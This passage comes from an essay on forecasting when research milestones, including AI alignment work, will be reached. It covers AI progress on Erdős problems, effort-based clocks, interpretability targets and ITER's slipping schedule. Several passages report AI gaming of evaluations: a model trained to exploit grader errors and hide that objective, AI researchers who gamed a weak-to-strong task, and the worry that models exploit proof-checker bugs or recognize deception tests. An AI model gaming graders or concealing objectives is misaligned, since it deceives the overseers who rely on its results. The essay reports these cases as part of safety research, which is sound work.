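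This result is surprising because conjectures vary a lot in difficulty, and a mixture of hazard rates should produce a heavy tail. One possible explanation is that the list is missing most of the easy conjectures, since one that someone proves within two years rarely becomes famous enough to be included. Another is that the conjectures that survive longest are probably the hardest, but they have also received more attention in recent decades because there are far more mathematicians than in 1800, and the two effects could roughly cancel. Bergal doesn't test either explanation.

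Bergal warns of several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high. Especially hard conjectures may also become more notable, which would make the rate look too low for research problems in general. The data also include few cases from the last hundred years. The bias toward hard conjectures is probably the most important for a forecaster, because a typical open problem in AI safety is not a famous conjecture and may be much easier. Bergal suggests using the result as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones.

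### AI and the Erdős problems

The data stop in 2020, before AI could contribute much to research mathematics. The clearest evidence of what has changed since comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before he died in 1996. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that lists them as open or solved.

The Erdős problems site changed 111 problems from open to solved during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. That is between five and six a month. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools then helped move about 100 more to solved between October 2025 and February 2026, or about 25 a month. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

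These figures overstate how much faster mathematicians were solving problems, because most of the early help from AI consisted of finding old solutions. On Christmas morning 2025, for example, two young enthusiasts announced that an AI model had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In a record of durations, Problem 333 had been wrongly coded as censored (still open), and the announcement led to a correction rather than a new solution. Scientific American did count at least two original proofs that an AI had produced by then with little human input. The site had also added a comment section in August 2025, which attracted more people to the problems.

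Original results followed within months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946 and most mathematicians had believed. Outside Erdős's list, the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimization method that had been open for 42 years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back to the model. He solved a simplified version in about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

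Lists of successes can't be used to calculate a hazard rate because they leave out the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", following a criticism by the mathematician Terence Tao. Four projects did report how many problems they tried.

| Project | Problems tried | Result | Share with a new result |
|---|---|---|---|
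| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 4 solved, and old solutions found for 9 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems written in formal logic | 9 solved | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best of five AIs | 68 problems open in August 2026 | 2 solved | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems across mathematics | 372 solved at least in part | 9% |

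The rising percentages aren't directly comparable, because the problems and budgets differ. Bloom chose the 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from those that were still unsolved after the earlier attempts, and each AI had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four AIs solved none.

OpenAI's release is the largest of the four, with 372 results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

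If 63% of 372 problems were fully solved, that is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. At the rate in the AI Impacts data, solving that many problems in a collection of 4,000 would take about ten years. The comparison is rough because the collections contain different problems, but a forecaster who expected the old rate to continue would have been badly wrong about this collection.

### Two famous problems

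The Exponential Time Hypothesis stayed open for 27 years before two companies refuted it within days of each other. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written refutation with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published a separate refutation that week, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Two researchers soon posted simpler versions, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The timing of the two companies' results suggests that a general increase in ability mattered more than one lucky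 idea.

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays that this proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, while most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts.

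At the start of 2026, a forecaster could have used either of two standard methods to estimate the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved that year. The exponential curve gives 0.6%. The time-invariant rule, with 166 years already elapsed, gives 1/167, which is also 0.6%. The two methods rest on opposite assumptions about whether a problem's age matters, but neither accounts for the change in research capacity.

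One solved problem can't show that a 0.6% forecast was wrong, especially if the problem drew attention because it was solved. The collection of 4,000 problems is better evidence, and it also shows how uneven the change was, since more than 90% of them stayed open. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

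Fortnow's record is a good reason for humility about forecasts, whether they predict fast or slow progress. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of a researcher's informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI was finding the proofs itself. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that he has "given up predicting what AI will prove next".

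How long a problem stayed open depends on the researchers working on it as well as on the problem itself. When research capacity jumps, past durations therefore become a poor guide, even if the forecaster chose the correct tail for the distribution of the old data. The new rate of progress may not last either. A stronger system's first pass solves the problems that suit it, and the remaining ones are harder on average, so a second pass by the same system should solve fewer.

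### The effort clock

On an effort clock, a problem's age is the total research effort spent on it so far, E. If ΔE is the effort expected in the coming period, the time-invariant rule gives

Pr(solved in the coming period) = ΔE / (E + ΔE)

If a problem has been open for ten years and we measure effort in calendar time, E is ten years and ΔE is one, so the chance of a solution in the next year is 1/11, or about 9%. If we instead measure the work done, and the cumulative total is doubling every year, the coming year will bring as much work as all the previous years combined. ΔE then equals E, and the chance is 50%.

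The tail usually matters less than this. The table compares the rule, which has a heavy tail, with a constant hazard rate per unit of effort. Both start with a 9% chance for an average past year's worth of work.

| Tail | Next year, calendar clock | Next year, effort clock | Next three years, calendar clock | Next three years, effort clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (time-invariant rule) | 9% | 50% | 23% | 88% |
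| Constant hazard rate | 9% | 61% | 25% | 99.9% |

Changing the assumed tail of the distribution of how long problems stay open moves the forecast for the next year by at most 11 percentage points, while switching between calendar time and research effort moves it by more than 40. The forecast also depends heavily on the starting rate. With the AI Impacts rate of 0.6% for an average past year, the same doubling of effort gives a forecast of only about 6%.

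Under the time-invariant rule, the probability that a problem is still open halves whenever cumulative effort doubles. If cumulative effort doubles every year, the problem has a constant 50% chance of being solved in each year that it remains open. The distribution of solution times is then exponential in calendar time, although it is heavy-tailed in effort. The growth of mathematics could have produced the exponential curve for conjectures in a similar way.

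Such growth can't continue for ever. Suppose cumulative effort doubles each year for two years, and the amount of work per year then stays at its new level. The yearly chance is 50% in each of the first two years, 33% in the third and 25% in the fourth. Once the growth stops, the yearly chance falls as the Lindy effect predicts, but from a much higher starting rate.

The hardest part of using the clock is choosing a unit. Suppose that each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had already received ten researcher-years of work, or about 20,000 hours. If three hours of AI computing counted as three researcher-hours, the rule would predict a success rate of 0.015%. The actual rate, including partial solutions, was about 9%. For the rule to predict that rate, each three-hour run would have to count as about 2,050 hours, or roughly one researcher-year. This conversion depends on the assumed ten years and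 wouldn't carry over to other fields, but it shows that a simple count of hours can greatly understate research effort.

Extra work can also be redundant. A thousand copies of one model, or a thousand people who read the same papers, may all try the same few ideas. If progress depends on the square root of cumulative effort, doubling that effort gives a 29% chance of a solution instead of 50%.

Human effort may fall as AI effort rises. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was "no point anymore" once AI had started to solve them. A forecaster who adds AI work to the old human total could be counting people who have stopped working on the problems.

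### Checking an answer in alignment

The mathematical results hold up partly because other people could check them quickly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified Alpöge's proof one day after its release. The communities confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. They could do this without understanding the argument. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

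Even this process needed strengthening as AI improved. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in proof checkers during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. The remedy was to build checkers with proofs of their own correctness.

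Many claims about alignment can't be checked by a program, because there is no formal definition of a statement like "this model has no hidden aims". OpenAI's four-year goal depended on convincing a research community, which is much slower and less certain than an automated check. An AI that can produce a thousand candidate solutions a day adds little if people need a month to judge each one.

A result can also pass a formal test without having much practical use. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. A safety method could likewise satisfy a precise definition without making the models that companies use any safer. The milestone should therefore specify the models on which the method has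 to work.

Those models keep changing, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was the same problem in 2026 as in 1859. A test for deception that works on this year's model may fail on a successor that is better at recognizing tests. One way to represent this is to let the effort required grow as well. If cumulative effort multiplies by g each year and the effort required multiplies by h, with h no larger than g, the time-invariant rule becomes

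Pr(solved in the next year) = 1 − h/g

If g = 2 and the problem is fixed, h is 1 and the chance is 50%. If the requirement grows by half each year, the chance is 25%. If it doubles each year, the chance is zero, because the additional research only keeps pace with the requirement. Nobody has measured h for an alignment problem, so a forecaster should try several values.

### AI systems doing alignment research

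AI has made the most progress on alignment tasks that come with a score or a known answer. Anthropic's automated red-teaming, for example, had human submissions as a benchmark and finished early.

Finding a hidden objective is closer to the central problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic later had an AI agent investigate the same model. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

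Parallel work helps less than it would if the investigations were independent. If each independent attempt had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. But an investigator also has to recognize which of several conflicting answers is right, which is difficult without an answer key.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether AI could invent methods, not just apply them. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. It stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

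Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and submitting ideas to an automatic grader. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, they reached 0.97. If the two people worked eight-hour days, the AI team used about seven times as many hours.

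The result was much weaker outside the original setting. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but 0.47 on coding tasks. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some of the AI researchers also gamed the task. One skipped the teacher by telling the strong model to choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually correct. Anthropic detected and excluded such entries, but this required people who knew what the experiment was meant to measure.

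These experiments suggest that an effort clock should count AI work at close to full value only when an automatic grader measures what the milestone requires. Where people have to judge the result, their time may be the better unit of effort. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the number of competent reviewers grows by 20% a year, the rate of progress may grow only as fast as the number of reviewers.

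### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is a useful case because it has a prominent target date and no agreed test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030–2035. Because the two descriptions are similar but the prediction is for later, the 2027 date looks more like an ambitious target than a median forecast.

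"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Most" requires a list of problems to measure against, and "reliably" requires a minimum detection rate and a limit on false alarms. Researchers can create such a list by planting problems in a model, as Marks and colleagues did, but a method that finds planted problems could still miss those that arise naturally in training. A better milestone might be that an interpretability team finds at least 40 of 50 varied problems that an outside team planted in a current frontier model, with no more than five false alarms.

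Interpretability has become part of ordinary safety testing, as Anthropic's recent model reports show. That is progress since 2025, but including interpretability evidence in a report is a much lower standard than detecting most problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on narrower problems where it could measure success. This change may produce useful tools sooner, but it also suggests that progress towards complete reverse-engineering looked slow.

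If the deadline is the end of 2027, about 13 months remained as of early December 2026. The time-invariant rule gives very different answers depending on which clock is used and whether the target moves.

| Clock | Target | Chance of success by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, starting in April 2025 | Fixed | 40% |
| Calendar, starting ten years earlier | Fixed | 8% |
| Effort, doubling every year | Fixed | 53% |
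| Effort, doubling every year | Required effort grows by half each year | 27% |
| Effort, doubling every year | Required effort doubles each year | 0% |

The first row is the easiest to reject, because researchers were studying the insides of neural networks long before Amodei's essay. The third depends on all new effort being useful and the models not changing, and neither assumption fits interpretability well. Faster research is a reason to go above the 8% in the second row, while more capable models and the lack of an agreed test are reasons to stay near it or go lower. A forecast of about 10% seems reasonable for a version of the aim that an outsider could check. That forecast should rise quickly if an outside team planted problems in a frontier model and the interpretability team found most of them.

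## What a missed or moved date adds

Forecasters can update on elapsed time and research effort without hearing from the people doing the work. A missed or moved date often comes with more information, such as an explanation, a new date or a change to the goal. If the forecast already accounts for elapsed time, only this additional information justifies a further update.

When a date is moved, forecasters can learn that a milestone will be late before its original deadline passes. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its secure research environment on May 5, 2026, ten days before it was due. A forecaster who looked only at the calendar that morning might still have given it a fair chance of finishing on time. The announcement cut that chance to almost zero.

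### What the reasons imply

Different causes of delay call for different revisions.

| Reason for the slip | What it changes | How to revise the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The owner moved staff or money elsewhere | The pace of work | Stop the effort clock until they return, and raise the chance of "never" slightly |
| The team found an obstacle | The effort still required | Give more weight to long durations |
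| The owner changed the scope | The milestone | Keep forecasting the old wording, and start a separate forecast for the new one |
| The owner dropped the goal | Who might finish it | Put this owner's chance near zero, and ask whether anyone else is trying |

If a milestone slips because its staff were moved to other work, the remaining work takes about as much effort as before, so the forecast should shift by roughly the length of the pause. A second or third reassignment is more worrying because it suggests that the milestone's owner will keep finding something more urgent. If the delay comes from an obstacle, the revision depends on whether the team knows how to fix it. A faulty part might add three months, but if a test for deception turns out to fail on newer models, nobody may know how to finish the work.

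Owners have a motive to give the more flattering reason. As Williams and Freund report, Anthropic has said that falling short of its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it. In the roadmap, Anthropic also promises to try not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute", which makes admitting this more awkward. Suppose 90% of owners who have moved their staff say so, and half of those who have hit an obstacle also blame a staff move. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, the explanation raises the probability of a real staff move from 50% to 64%, which is useful but far from proof. An owner who admits to an obstacle is easier to believe, since few would invent one.

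Anthropic gave both kinds of reason in its May notice. It justified moving resources to its broader security goal by citing the greater safety benefits. It also said that initial discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

The two reasons affect different milestones. The first phase was only an inventory and a rough estimate, which a team can produce whether or not isolated networks are practical. The staff move was the reason that mattered there, and a delay of a few months was a sensible forecast. The skepticism justified a longer forecast for the later goal of working on such networks.

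By October 19, Anthropic was planning to run its models in isolated environments "in the near future". This plan was narrower than moving all its research onto isolated networks, but anyone who had dismissed that idea in May would have had to reverse part of their revision. The skepticism deserved only moderate weight because it came from early discussions, and Anthropic had said it expected the first phase to give it a firmer view.

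In the other half of the same security goal, a change of scope can look like a change of name. Anthropic had promised a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove which model produced a given output. In October it reported a working prototype that checks this, and renamed the project "inference verification" because the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The milestone can count as met for someone who only needs a reliable check, but the original version should stay open for anyone who needs a proof.

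### Repeated misses

Missed dates can also help a forecaster judge whether a team knows how to reach its goal. Suppose, for illustration, that a project with a known route misses any given date 30% of the time, one with an unknown route misses 80% of the time, and the forecaster starts with even odds between them. By Bayes' rule, each miss multiplies the odds of an unknown route by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The probability of an unknown route rises to 73% after one miss, 88% after two and 95% after three.

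The chance of missing the next date changes less. It rises from 55% to 66% after the first miss and reaches only 77% after the third, because even a project with an unknown route meets a fifth of its dates.

A forecaster who began with a separate survival function for each route risks counting the first miss twice. If the work had a 30% chance of being unfinished at the first date under one function and an 80% chance under the other, removing the dates that have passed already produces the 73%. Later misses can add information, because the owner chose each new date knowing what had gone wrong before and was still too optimistic.

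The calculation also assumes that each miss has its own cause. A chip shortage that delays the first date may still be there at the second, whether or not the team knows the route. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cause of one miss persists and makes the next miss certain. After one miss, a project then has a 65% chance of missing the next date if the route is known and a 90% chance if it isn't. The second miss therefore multiplies the odds that the route is unknown by only 1.4.

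| Misses | Separate causes | 50% chance that the cause persists | Same cause throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 73% |

The same caution applies when one organization misses the dates for several goals. If a laboratory misses four dates in the months after its research director leaves, the misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

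### Why a sound forecast keeps moving later

A forecaster who moves a date later every year isn't necessarily biased, because many small delays can balance a few early completions, as in the earlier example of 1,000 open problems. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) makes the same argument about forecasts in general.

Pruss (2023) retells a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek in which a cable technician will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., with morning and afternoon equally likely. There is sure to be a moment after 8 a.m. when the technician hasn't arrived. Part of the morning has then passed, so an afternoon visit looks more likely than it did at first. The customer knows this in advance but has no reason to change the forecast beforehand, because a very early visit would move it much further toward the morning.

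A sound series of forecasts is a martingale, meaning that the average of the possible future values equals the present value. Carlsmith notes that a forecaster can still reasonably predict the direction of an update, and calls the opposite view a common misconception, but there are limits on what the forecaster can expect. For example, someone who gives a milestone a 10% chance today can have at most a 50% chance of ever raising that forecast to 20%.

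With a constant hazard rate, the expected remaining time never changes, so each year that passes without the milestone being reached makes the expected date one year later. Suppose 100 milestones each have a hazard rate of 0.25 per year and therefore take four years on average. About 22 finish in the first year, taking about six months on average. The table compares a sound forecaster, who always expects four more years, with an optimistic one, who always expects two.

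| Forecaster | Revision for the 78 unfinished | Average revision for the 22 finished | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 year later | 3.5 years earlier | No change |
| Optimistic | 1 year later | 1.5 years earlier | 0.44 years later |

Both forecasters revise every unfinished milestone by the same amount, so you can't tell them apart by looking at overdue projects alone. The difference appears when finished milestones are included. The sound forecaster's early finishes offset the small delays, while the optimist's dates predictably move later by an average of about five months each year.

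### Testing a forecaster's record

Economists developed tests for this kind of bias in the 1980s. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions that major forecasters made to their forecasts of the same events between 1978 and 1982. Such revisions should fluctuate randomly if forecasters use all their information. Instead, the forecasters responded slowly to news, which is consistent with reluctance to make large, sudden changes.

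Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available at the time. His weaker version considers only past forecasts and requires that revisions be uncorrelated with earlier ones. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of them, meaning that a forecaster who had just raised an estimate was likely to raise it again.

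A safety forecaster can make the same mistake by repeatedly moving a date three months later in response to a serious obstacle. But it would be unfair to apply Nordhaus's test only to completion dates for unfinished milestones, because the sound forecaster in the table also moves those dates later every year.

Group forecasts can also lag because some forecasters don't return to update their predictions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* discusses an example in which many people give an event an 80% chance, and then news reduces the true chance to 10%. If the first group doesn't return and a few new people arrive each day, the average falls gradually, even though everyone paying attention has already changed their mind. Metaculus uses a better method than a plain average, but the piece suggests that this may not avoid the problem entirely.

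The simplest test of completion-date forecasts is whether about half of the milestones finish by their median dates. The test needs one frozen forecast per milestone and should include every milestone whose median date has passed, finished or not. If only five of a forecaster's 20 milestones finished in time, the forecasts were probably too optimistic, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer about 2% of the time. Three out of ten is much weaker evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer about 17% of the time. Both percentages assume the milestones are independent, so a shared cause of delay makes a bad result weaker evidence of poor forecasting.

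The test works for medians but not for averages. With a constant hazard rate, 63% of milestones finish before their expected dates.

A forecaster could pass the median test and still overreact or underreact to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a sound forecaster's beliefs should, on average, move as much as their uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of a yes.

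Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of completion in each of the next two years. It then has a 75% chance of finishing within two years, so the initial uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. After one year the forecast moves to either 100% or 50%, a squared change of 0.0625 either way. If it moves to 50%, which happens half the time, the second year adds 0.25. The squared changes therefore total 0.0625 + 0.125 on average, which is also 0.1875. Across many resolved questions, a total well above the initial uncertainty suggests overreaction, and a total well below it suggests the forecaster is ignoring news or was too unsure to begin with.

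### The official dates for ITER

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has one of the best-documented series of moved dates. Its main early milestone was "first plasma", when the machine would first create the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens. The later goal is to run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its main fusion experiments.

Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Adopts New Schedule* (2009) gives 2016 as the original date for first plasma. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018, but measuring from that date would leave out the first two years of delay. The table also uses the schedule ITER (2010) announced, the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, and ITER's later announcements.

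| Announced | First plasma, or start of research | Time ahead | Start with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late 2008 | 2016 | Unclear | Not given |
| June 2009 | Late 2018 | 9.5 years | Mid-2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | 9.3 years | March 2027 |
| 2012 | 2020 | About 8 years | Not given |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 9.5 years | 2035 |
| July 2024 | 2034 | About 10 years | 2039 |

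Between 2009 and 2024, ITER's official start date moved about 15 years later. A sound forecast with a constant hazard rate would also slip about a year per year, but ITER's dates weren't forecasts of that kind. *2025 Earliest Date for ITER Operation, Panel Says* (Fusion Power Associates, 2016) reports that in 2016 an independent panel called 2025 the "earliest possible technically achievable date". The panel warned that the plan had no allowance for unexpected problems and ignored known limits on the members' budgets. An earliest possible date is at the early end of the distribution, so a forecaster who used it as the median would almost certainly have been too optimistic.

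Banks (2016) reported in *ITER fusion-reactor schedule slips by five years* that the US Department of Energy thought 2025 was not realistic and suggested 2028. Even 2028 now looks at least six years too early if the current plan holds.

ITER's governing council was more confident in 2016 because the project had met all its recent milestones on or ahead of schedule. But ITER's *It's now official* (2016) says the council had approved those milestones, which covered 2016 and 2017, only in November 2015. Meeting near-term milestones for about seven months is weak evidence that the project will meet a date more than nine years away. Each new official date in the series therefore deserved nearly full weight as evidence that ITER would not start sooner, but much less weight as an estimate of when it would start.

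Official dates can also stay in place long after they are publicly known to be wrong. According to ITER (2024), it had been public knowledge since October 2020 that first plasma in 2025 was not achievable. The replacement schedule came almost four years later, and a forecaster who waited for it would have kept using the 2025 date until then.

ITER blamed its delay on the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, quality problems and planning that was "too optimistic". The pandemic could have delayed almost any large project, so it is weak evidence about ITER's future dates. The other causes are more relevant, especially since they include repairs to key components.

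The 2024 plan also redefined the milestone. First plasma in 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test with hydrogen, which ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called "rather symbolic". Under the new plan, ITER starts in 2034 with a much more complete machine that can begin serious research. The two dates are about nine years apart, but full magnetic energy slipped by only three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the start of operation with deuterium and tritium slipped by four.

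The new schedule has a better early record. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of plan in 2024 and 2025. By late November 2026, it had installed seven of the nine large modules that form the reactor's core and was about six months ahead of schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The installed modules are stronger evidence than the 2016 milestones were, because the project can't finish without them. Crews still have to weld the modules into one sealed chamber and install and test the other systems.

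In the IT schedule data, the median project took 24% longer than planned. The same overrun on the ten years between the 2024 announcement and 2034 would put the median start in late 2036, or around the middle of that year if ITER keeps its six-month lead. IT projects are only loosely comparable to ITER, and ITER's earlier plans overran by much more than 24%, so a somewhat later median would also be reasonable.

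### A routine for revising and scoring

*The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) would call a forecast scientific only if it is a verifiable prediction. For a completion date, that means writing down probabilities before the outcome is known and keeping old versions of the forecast.

1. At fixed intervals, such as every three months, record the median and the probability of completion by several dates. Do this even when there is no news.
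2. After a slip, record the old and new dates, the day of the announcement, any change in wording and the stated reason. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is a useful model. One forecaster's entry for July 2025, for example, gives a median of 2033 for AGI and attributes the change partly to corrections in the underlying model.
3. Remove the dates that have passed and rescale the rest.
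4. Revise for the reason, after considering how likely the owner would be to give it if something else were true.
5. Treat a new official date as an early bound, unless the owner has a good record with similar dates or has stated a probability of meeting this one.
6. Check whether the next revision would be later on average, with early completion included among the possible outcomes. If so, move the forecast now.

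The Brier score measures how far a forecast's recorded probability was from the outcome at each date. It is the squared difference between the two, where the outcome is 1 if the work was complete and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of completion within one year, 70% within two and 80% within three. Another gives 80%, 90% and 95%. The work finishes after 18 months, so the outcomes are 0, 1 and 1. The first forecaster's scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, an average of 0.13. The second does better at years two and three but averages 0.22 because they were confident and wrong about year one.

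If the milestone is still open after two years, only the first two dates count so far. If its owner withdraws it and nobody else takes it up, it counts as unfinished at every later date, because the forecast should have included the chance that it would never be finished.

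## The chance that safety work finishes before the capability it is meant for

A safety result is in time only if it arrives before the capability it is meant for, whether or not it meets its original deadline. Anyone who needs the result therefore has to compare the revised forecast with a capability timeline to estimate how likely the safety work is to finish first. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to account for AI progress that shifts both dates and to choose a capability timeline when informed forecasters disagree and keep revising their dates.

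### Combining two distributions

If the two dates are independent, a forecaster can go through the possible completion dates one by one. Each contributes the chance that the safety work finishes then, multiplied by the chance that the capability has not arrived yet:

Pr(safety first) = ∫ f(t) C(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of finishing the safety work at time t, and C(t) is the capability's survival function, the probability that the capability has not arrived by time t.

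The safety test in the first example of survival functions had a 50% chance of being finished in its first year, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Suppose the capability has chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 20% of arriving in the same years. If both dates fall in the same row of the table, each is equally likely to come first.

| Year | Safety work finishes | Capability arrives | Capability still absent at completion | Product |
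|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 55% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Later | 15% | 20% | 10% | 1.5% |

The products add up to a 72% chance that the safety work finishes first. If neither has happened after a year, removing the first row from both distributions and rescaling them gives 54%. After a second such year, the chance is 40%. It falls because most of the original 72% came from early finishes, while the capability's most likely year is still ahead. Rescaling only the safety forecast after the first year would give 49%, which is too low because the capability forecast would still include dates that have passed.

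With constant hazard rates, s for the safety work and c for the capability, the integral becomes

Pr(safety first) = s / (s + c)

If the safety result and the capability have constant hazard rates s and c, the safety result comes first with probability s/(s + c), because their chances of happening in any short interval are in the ratio s to c. A constant hazard rate is inversely proportional to the median, so this probability also equals the capability's median divided by the sum of the two medians. If the medians are 15 years for safety and 8 for the capability, the chance is 8/23, or about 35%. It stays the same as long as neither event happens, since both distributions are memoryless. A 10% chance that the safety work never finishes would lower it to 31%.

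The chance depends on more than the two medians. If both dates kept their medians but followed bell curves with standard deviations of two years, the chance would be below 1%. The 35% estimate depends on a real possibility that the safety work finishes very early or the capability comes very late.

### A calculation from 2022

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. They then tried to do the same for when alignment would be solved. Very few had ever analysed that date, and the few who gave one ended up at 2037.

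Members of the group used this to estimate the probability that the solution would arrive before a weak form of AGI. They modelled the solution date as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared random draws from it with random draws from Metaculus' forecast for weak AGI. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws. They described the starting assumption as optimistic and meant the result as an illustration, but it is useful to examine because its faults are easy to repeat.

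About 7% of that normal distribution lies before 2022. Nobody had solved alignment by then, yet the calculation counted those draws as safety work finishing first. Removing them and rescaling gives (58.7 − 6.7)/93.3, or about 56%. The correction is small here, but the same mistake would matter more for a milestone that was already overdue.

The calculation also treated the two dates as independent. A reader objected at the time, and the group agreed that many dynamics could link them.

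A third problem arose when the group next took the average probability of an AI catastrophe from 24 researchers, 28.73%, and reduced it to allow for the chance that somebody solves alignment first. The group's overall figures, combined with its 90% chance that a solution would lead to a good outcome, lower the risk to about 14%. But researchers who estimate the risk from AGI have presumably already considered that alignment might be solved, so the reduction counts that chance twice.

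Metaculus forecasters were much less hopeful in the same year. *AI safety and timelines*, a Metaculus essay that uses the site's forecasts from April 2022, reports a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before the first AGI. The solution could be alignment or another approach, such as restricting what an AI can do, but it would not count if it were found after AGI, even if that was before superintelligence. The median date for AGI was 2037, down from 2043 earlier in the writing of the essay.

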